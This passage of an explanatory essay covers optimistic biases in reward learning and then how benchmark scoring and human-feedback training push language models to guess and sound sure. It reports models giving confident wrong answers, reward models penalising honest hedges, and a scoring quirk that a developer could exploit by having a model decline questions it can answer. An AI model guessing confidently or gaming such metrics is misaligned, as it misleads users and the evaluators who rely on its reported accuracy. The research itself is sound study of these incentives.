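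The psychologist David Dunning argued instead that people often misjudge themselves because the world doesn't give them the information they need. He also pointed out that if selection favoured positive illusions, they should be strongest in tasks that matter for survival and reproduction. McKay and Dennett acknowledged that nobody had compared tasks in this way, and that it was still unclear whether people reliably have such illusions where the theory predicts them.

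## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

Even someone with plenty of information can come to expect too much, if good outcomes change their expectations more than bad ones do.

Psychologists study this with a simple gambling task. A person chooses again and again between two options that pay out at different rates, and has to find the better one by trial and error. The usual model of this learning keeps one number for each option, an estimate V of what it pays. After each outcome r, the estimate moves part of the way towards r. In the biased version, the size of the step depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected:

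if r > V, then V rises by a × (r − V)

if r < V, then V falls by b × (V − r)

The learning rates a and b are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 0.2, b is 0.1, and the estimate starts at 0.5. A payoff of 1 raises it to 0.6, and a payoff of 0 then lowers it to 0.54, which is still above the average payoff of 0.5.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A win raises the estimate by a × (1 − V), and a loss lowers it by b × V. The estimate stops drifting when the rises and falls balance on average:

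p × a × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × b × V

Solving for V gives

V = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The estimate keeps fluctuating around this value because each new outcome moves it a little. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) derives a more general version and points out that only the ratio of the two rates affects this value. Rates of 0.02 and 0.01 bring the estimate to the same value as 0.2 and 0.1, but more slowly.

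With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the formula gives these long-run estimates:

| True chance of a payoff | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

All four estimates are too high. But the estimates for the two poor options are now 15 points apart instead of 10, while those for the two rich options are only 6 points apart.

The gap matters because people don't always choose the option they value more. In the usual model, the chance of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)), where T sets how random the choice is. If T is 0.1, a learner with accurate estimates picks the better option 73% of the time in either pair. The biased learner picks it about 82% of the time in the poor pair and 64% in the rich one.

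In *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer (2010) compared three simulated learners on these same pairs of options. The one that learned more from gains did best when the options gave rewards 10% and 20% of the time, and the one that learned more from losses did best when they gave rewards 80% and 90% of the time. This optimistic bias therefore helps when rewards are rare and hurts when they are common.

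### Seeing what the other option would have paid

The bias helps in more situations when the learner also finds out what reward the rejected option would have given. In simulations by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, the biased learner gave extra weight to good outcomes for the option it chose and bad outcomes for the one it rejected. Both kinds of outcome confirm the learner's choice, so this is a confirmation bias more than simple optimism.

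In one example, two options gave a reward 65% and 35% of the time, and the learner used a learning rate of 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for the rest. Its estimate for the better option settled near 0.8. If it nearly always chooses that option, swapping the two rates in the formula gives an estimate of about 0.19 for the worse one. The learner therefore sees a gap of about 60 points instead of the true 30, so randomness in its choices rarely leads it to pick the worse option.

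Across many pairs of payoff rates, the best biased learners earned on average 1.6% to 5.5% more than learners that averaged all past outcomes, depending on how random the choices were. When choices had no randomness, the learners that averaged outcomes earned about 0.2% more.

Too much bias can keep a learner choosing the worse option. Suppose two options give a reward 60% and 40% of the time, and the learner always picks the one it values more. If early luck favours the worse option, the learner can get stuck with it if it learns more than 1.5 times as fast from confirming outcomes as from disconfirming ones. If it learns four times as fast, its estimates would settle at about 0.73 for the worse option and 0.27 for the better one. A long enough run of surprising outcomes might make it switch, but until then it gets less reward than it could.

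### Would selection favour the bias?

In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated the evolution of learning rates in 1,000 learners over 200 generations, with 160 choices per generation. The worst 5% in every generation left no descendants, and the best 5% left two each. The learners saw only the outcome of the option they chose.

In six of the seven environments where payoff rates stayed fixed, every run ended with learners that learned more from good outcomes. In the richest environment, with payoff rates of 45% and 95%, 64% of runs ended with pessimistic learners. Hoxha and colleagues explain that it is generally better to learn more from whichever outcome is rarer.

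The long-run formula doesn't fully account for these results. The bias also evolved when the options paid 25% and 75% of the time, even though learning rates of 0.2 for good outcomes and 0.1 for bad ones would slightly shrink the estimated gap between them, from 50 points to 46. But the learners had only 20 tries with each pair, so their estimates had little time to settle. Ignoring some losses probably helps a learner that has found the better option stay with it after a little bad luck.

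Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones is a better example of a useful error than most in error management theory, because the limitation that makes it useful is specified. The learner's choices are noisy, and exaggerating the differences between its estimates makes the noise affect those choices less. But a learner could also keep accurate estimates and respond more strongly to small differences between them. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz take the noise as given in their simulations and don't explain why natural selection wouldn't have removed it.

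### Do people learn this way?

*Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 85 people in total. Participants saw four pairs of abstract symbols, each pair 24 times, and chose one symbol each time. Each symbol paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time. In the first experiment, the learning rates that best fitted people's choices averaged 0.36 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.22 for worse-than-expected ones. In the second, where a bad outcome meant losing €0.50, the averages were 0.45 and 0.18.

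The averages combine two different groups. A model with a single learning rate for good and bad outcomes better described half of the 50 people in the first experiment. The other half learned almost nothing from bad outcomes, with average learning rates of 0.27 for good outcomes and 0.04 for bad ones. Given enough tries, someone with exactly those rates would value a symbol that pays 25% of the time as if it paid 69% of the time.

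When both symbols in a pair paid 25% of the time, the bias made people stick to a groundless preference. The optimistic half chose their favourite on 73% of tries, compared with 62% for the others. When one symbol was better, the two halves found it about equally often, so the bias had no clear effect on how well they did.

People might also repeat a choice out of habit. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that habit can look like biased learning even in a model designed to separate the two. They simulated people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat their choices. Fitting the usual model to the simulated choices produced a false learning bias. In one design, this bias disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, whereas real experiments usually have 200 to 400.

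They then reanalysed ten published experiments to test whether the measured bias was larger than habit alone would produce. It was larger in five experiments by one measure and in four by another. When they combined all ten, the bias remained clear by both measures. Some people therefore probably learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, though fewer experiments demonstrate this than the original analyses suggested.

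*Devaluation of Unchosen Options* offers another explanation for why people stick with one option. They may lower their opinion of the options they don't choose, even if they give good news no extra weight. The paper's Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than the model with two learning rates did.

The bias also changes with circumstances. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports an experiment that varied how informative good and bad outcomes were. People learned more from whichever kind was more informative. This fits the simulations, in which the best bias depends on the environment.

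### Good news about the future

Other researchers have asked people directly what they expect. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people estimate their chances of misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, told them how common each event was among people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected.

Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method could produce this result even if people reasoned without bias. Suppose a careful driver believes that 20% of drivers will have a serious accident, and puts her own chance at 11% because she thinks her odds are half the average. She then learns that the true figure is 15%. Accidents are rarer than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate to about 8%. A researcher who compares only the 11% and the 15% will count the 15% as bad news and conclude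 that she ignored it.

Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that, after correcting for faults in Shah's experiments, they found that people also updated optimistically about pleasant events. They also said that Shah's simulations of unbiased people had started from biased data. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues, including Shah, reported that the same lopsided updating appears with neutral events, which people neither hope for nor fear. Optimism can't explain that result, so the standard method can produce the pattern without optimism.

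Lefebvre and colleagues pointed out that the gambling experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenters set the odds and people win real money. The experiments show that a similar bias may exist in learning from rewards, but they can't show that Sharot's participants had it.

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that people learned more from good news than from bad outside the pandemic, but about equally from both during it, because they took less notice of the good news. If the bias came only from the method, the method would have to produce it at one time and not the other. That could happen if people's starting estimates changed, so the finding doesn't settle whether the bias comes only from the method.

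### Language models that learn within a prompt

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt, the text it receives, without any change to its internal settings. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave a version of the gambling task to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. In the prompt, they described four casinos with two slot machines each, listed the results so far, and asked which machine to play next.

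The learning rates that best fitted the model's choices were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones, a much stronger bias than in people. With those rates, the average long-run estimate for a machine that pays 25% of the time would be about 0.74.

When the prompt also gave the results of the machine the model hadn't chosen, the bias reversed for that machine, as it does in people. When the prompt attributed some plays to someone else, the bias disappeared for those plays, so a change in wording was enough to change how the model used the same kind of evidence.

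Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on tasks like these. The networks developed the same three patterns and outperformed both Claude and people. This suggests that the bias can be a good strategy for the task, and that reward alone can produce it. But Claude may have learned its bias from human writing, so the result doesn't explain where Claude's bias came from.

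The objection about habit applies here too, because Schubert and colleagues didn't include a tendency to repeat choices in their models. They acknowledge that some other process could account for the pattern. Claude v1.3 is also several generations old, so its learning rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

### A belief or a decision weight?

The estimate V may be a belief about how often an option gives a reward, or only a decision weight, a number that affects choices without representing what the person expects. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* treats V as a belief and says the bias leads to over-optimistic expectations. But researchers usually infer V from people's choices, and the same choices can have other causes.

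Suppose someone can choose between a certain €5 and an even chance of €10. If their learning rate is 0.2 for good outcomes and 0.1 for bad ones, they will come to value the gamble at about €6.67 and will prefer it. Someone who knows that the chance is 50% but enjoys risk will prefer it too. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes the two learning rates as a source of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) say that their experiments can't distinguish learning about values from learning about probabilities.

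V may not even exist in this form. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumption that a few running values both summarise past rewards and drive the next choice. If people use their memory of past outcomes in more than one way, a number that predicts their choices may not match what they would report if asked.

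For these reasons, I would call the inflated estimate in the gambling task a decision weight until someone shows that people also state inflated probabilities when they are rewarded for accuracy. Sharot's research comes closer to measuring belief because participants did state probabilities, but its evidence of bias is also the most disputed.

If V turns out to be a belief, it would be an unusual candidate for an adaptive misbelief, because its benefit comes from the error itself. A doting parent's belief would help just as much if it were true. But as long as its choices are noisy, the learner choosing between options that pay 10% and 20% of the time does better with estimates 15 points apart than with accurate estimates, which would be only 10 points apart.

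## How right-or-wrong scoring pays a language model to guess

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know". Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

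Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give two reasons why language models produce falsehoods. Training a model to predict text leads it to produce some falsehoods even if everything in the text is true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which favours models that guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The four first circulated the argument in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

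### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out a woman's birthday if it never appeared in that text. But a sentence beginning "She was born on" still needs a date, and any date would be plausible.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is writing statements. The other is sorting a pile of statements into true and false, where half the pile is true and the other half consists of falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. A statement counts as true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise. They prove that

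share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × share missorted − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements whose probability is above 1/E and how often those statements occur in the training text. If both figures are 30%, δ is zero. Having a δ of zero is a much weaker requirement than being well calibrated at every level of confidence.

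Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model wrote these statements too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, and training usually makes such easy improvements.

Suppose a model has no information about the woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore sorts all the dates as false, which is wrong for the true half of the pile, so it missorts 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model will write a wrong date that often, because it picks the right one only once in 365 tries.

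A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never write a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated because it would write "I don't know" far more often than the people who wrote the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the four authors, cites OpenAI tests in which a model's later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration.

The number of falsehoods that pretraining causes depends partly on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. If 20 of the 100 birds you see in a day belong to species that you see only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species you haven't yet seen that day. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays a model will be asked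 for are missing from the text, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full bound subtracts some corrections:

share of falsehoods ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen only once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that memorises every fact in its training text and guesses the rest. Its error rate would be about 20% at most, so the bound is close to the best possible.

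Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model writes the phrase about as often as it appears in that text, but people wrote it about gaps in their own knowledge, which may differ from the gaps in the model's.

Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship between facts that appear only once, calibration and hallucination. Hallucinations also have other causes. Models often invent references, even though most books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network can store even repeated facts badly. Models also miscount the letters in words because they process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter.

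The proof assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when the questions differ.

Pretraining does not reward confidence, so a false birthday from a pretrained model is what McKay and Dennett call a tolerated limit. If overconfidence in models resembles an adaptive misbelief, something after pretraining must favour it.

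### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong scoring awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for a birthday it doesn't know. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining guarantees zero. However uncertain the model is, some answer has a chance of being right, so abstaining never has the best expected score.

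Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 50 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the other 50 and gets about 60 right and 40 wrong in total. The second leaves them blank and gets 50 right and none wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring gives no points for either a wrong answer or a blank, so the first model scores about ten points higher.

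Kalai and colleagues looked at ten standard tests (benchmarks) that feature on popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which other models grade replies to real users out of 10. Even on WildBench, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for a wrong answer, while still giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

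p − (1 − p) × L

The model should answer when this is above zero, which means when

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold for answering works the same way as an animal's threshold for fleeing. A wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm, and a point lost by not answering to a miss.

| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
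| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

In the test of 100 questions, any penalty above 0.25 points per wrong answer would give the cautious model the higher score. A test could also give partial credit for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Credit of 0.75 points makes the same choice best for a model as a penalty of 3 points.

### A cautious model and a bold one

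Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once without mentioning the scoring, then again with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
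| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but the share of questions it got wrong was also 56 percentage points higher. A penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the note, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so the first comparison had made it look less knowledgeable because it was more cautious.

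GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When a note told it to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on roughly one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined. Without the note, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer.

### Telling models how they will be scored

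The comparison suggests stating the scoring rule in the question, a remedy Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. They tried it on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers wanted to know whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it replies "I don't know". The idea is that a model that is guessing will often give a different answer the second time.

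The researchers ran each model with and without the check, first on the questions alone and then with the scoring rule added. Each cell below shows the model's average score without the check, followed by its average score with it.

| | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
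| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Grok 4, the check cut wrong answers from 47% to 15% of all questions but lowered accuracy by 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

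With the rule stated, the check raised every score, even with no penalty. But the comparison with no penalty slightly favors the method. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. This version never abstains, so it can't lose accuracy by abstaining.

The second column also shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, because the models adjust to it. Without the check, Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt included the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, so it had been declining questions that it could sometimes get right.

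Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, although the prompt required 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were correct. The check improved the models' scores at both penalties.

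The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't try to equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model is best. Each model can still be compared with itself, and the check had the same effect on all four.

### Choosing models and training them

Right-or-wrong scoring could make models overconfident in two ways. Developers might keep only the models and methods that score well. Or they might use the scores as rewards in training, which would change the model directly.

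The experiment supports only the first of these. It shows that a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would drop one that prevents many wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers use benchmark scores this way when they choose data, network designs and training algorithms. They carry what worked into the next model, which is something like the copying that Millikan requires for a proper function.

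But developers don't have to base their decisions on these scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on that test can't have been the company's only concern.

The second process is closer to Garson's example of the crying infant. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a question's answer correctly, and during training it guesses half the time and abstains the other half. Under right-or-wrong scoring, its guesses score 0.2 on average and its abstentions score 0. Reward training will therefore make the model guess more often. Over many such questions, it could stop abstaining without becoming more confident in its answers.

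This follows from how reward training works, but Kalai and colleagues trained no models, so their experiment can't show how large the effect is. In a talk, Vempala argues that training after pretraining punishes "I don't know" as much as an error, but also describes the work as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI claims more cautiously that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess, but do not directly cause hallucinations. How much reward training adds depends on what developers reward, and a company can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public leaderboards score them.

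### Objections and replies

OpenAI argues that improving accuracy will not by itself eliminate hallucinations. A perfectly accurate model would never hallucinate, and web search already helps with obscure facts, but accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer or are too ambiguous. A model can still avoid hallucinating on those questions by abstaining, which can be easier for a model that knows less. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

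Developers who care about hallucination can also use existing benchmarks that penalise it. Kalai and colleagues answer that a few such tests have little influence when many others reward guessing, and they want to change the main benchmarks instead.

They acknowledge that their remedy has a practical weakness, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. The alternative is to leave the penalty unstated and fit it to the question, so that a wrong weight limit for a lift is penalized more heavily than an invented acronym. But somebody then has to decide how harmful each mistake is. Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining also leaves no room for "I'm not sure, but I would guess 1912", which is often the most useful answer.

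The results at high penalties are harder to reconcile with the argument. If models guess only because most tests reward it, they should stop when the prompt states a large penalty for wrong answers. The four models became more cautious but still answered far too often. A defender could reply that a habit learned under one rule persists under another, like the animal that keeps fleeing after food becomes scarce. The models' estimates of how likely they are to be right may also be inaccurate, in which case changing the scoring of finished models will only partly help.

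### Overconfidence in the models of late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions in which models are asked to state their confidence in each answer. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy but also gives most of them a calibration error, which is roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

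The most accurate model on the board gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39, and the next has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. The models just below them include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with an accuracy of 44.3% and an error of 38, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* as of May 2026. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, has an accuracy of 46.1%, but Scale Labs gives no calibration error for it.

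When Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, the first models tested on it got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. By August 2025, the best accuracy was 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50.

Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better judgement. A model that always claims to be 90% sure has a calibration error of 80 if it gets 10% of the answers right, but only 35 if it gets 55% right. The second-place model must have done more than get more answers right. Its accuracy was 46.5% and its calibration error was 20, so its average stated confidence can't have been above about 67%.

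The benchmark also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Its makers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks too, so a large gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on this benchmark doesn't mean the model is equally overconfident about easier questions.

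A model can also be well calibrated and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence. Abstention rates are therefore worth measuring as well as calibration error.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, does this with 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but a model from Anthropic had the highest net score. Even the best net scores were only slightly above zero.

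They have improved a lot since. The table shows results for three models that each had the highest accuracy at some point in 2026. The share of wrong answers is calculated from accuracy and net score. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5, and later Claude Fable 5.1, on the original questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
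|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the earlier models, mostly because it can answer more of the questions correctly. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not. About 87% of its answers are correct, which is high enough to make answering worthwhile under a penalty of 3 but not under a penalty of 9. It might have abstained more if the prompt had mentioned such a penalty.

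Other models abstain much more readily. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so they almost always abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so neither can have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Current models therefore need not be extremely overconfident, though the most accurate one still guesses often.

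At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the company's overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Another 10% goes to a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which is scored on accuracy alone.

The new rule can also reward too much caution. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and leaves 9 unanswered. Of the 21 questions it didn't get right, it answered 12 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 57%. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had left unanswered, the rate rises to 12 in 20, or 60%. That answer adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy but subtracts 0.14 through the hallucination rate. A developer could therefore raise such a model's ranking by making it decline a question it can answer.

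## How raters and customers reward a language model for sounding sure

Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so developers can't mark the replies right or wrong. Instead, they use human-feedback training, which rewards the replies people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training rewards a model for sounding sure, even when it is wrong.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

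Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to give the picked answer a higher score. In the usual method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the difference between two scores works as a prediction of what raters will choose:

chance that raters pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

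Suppose two answers are identical except that one begins "I'm not sure, but I think". If raters pick the one without those words 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 higher, even if it has no information about which answers are correct.

If training then did nothing but raise the language model's score, the model would eventually stop hedging altogether, even though 45% of the raters' choices went to the hedged answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The best compromise then multiplies the odds of a plain answer by

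e^(difference in score / strength of the penalty)

With a difference of 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.1, this is about 7.4. A model that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge about 12% of them.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for sounding sure in four public collections of paired answers. Expressions of doubt were slightly more common in the answers raters rejected than in those they chose (5.02% against 4.47%), and so were expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm certain" (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters seem to have preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or strong certainty. The differences are small, and the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

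A reward model trained on these collections showed a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of answers about capital cities, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. The formula implies that raters should pick a plain opening over a doubtful one more than 99% of the time, but in the collections they picked doubtful texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The openings didn't include an answer, though, so the scores may exaggerate the effect on complete replies.

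People treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a program's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up themselves. They chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening expressed doubt, they did so about 10% of the time.

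Leng and colleagues took two copies of the same answer and added a line to each, giving a confidence of 7 to 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Because the experiment compared only high confidence with low, it can't show whether the reward models raised scores for high confidence or only lowered them for low confidence.

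The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer included this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time, scored hedged answers above unhedged wrong ones.

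| Questions | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-MC) | 0.7% | 26.5% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| Facts with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) | 8.3% | 66.8% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench) | 10.0% | 43.0% |

In school mathematics, an unhedged wrong answer beat a hedged correct one almost three-quarters of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was the one exception to the general pattern. On PlausibleQA, it preferred hedged wrong answers to unhedged wrong ones 63% of the time.

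One of the five reward models was the one Zhou and colleagues had tested. Hedging lowered its accuracy by only 9.4 points, compared with 23 to 31 points for the four newer models. But the older model was already bad at recognising correct answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones in reward models, and subtracted it. This removed most of the bias against hedged answers and hardly affected the models' accuracy on a general test, so reward models can apparently score quality without penalising doubt. The team did not train any language models with the corrected scores.

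### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after the training that follows pretraining. The pretrained model was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the finished model was much less well calibrated. Both did equally well on average in multiple-choice exams, so the change wasn't just a loss of knowledge. But the comparison covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

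Other researchers have compared models at intermediate stages of training. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training but clustered near the top afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

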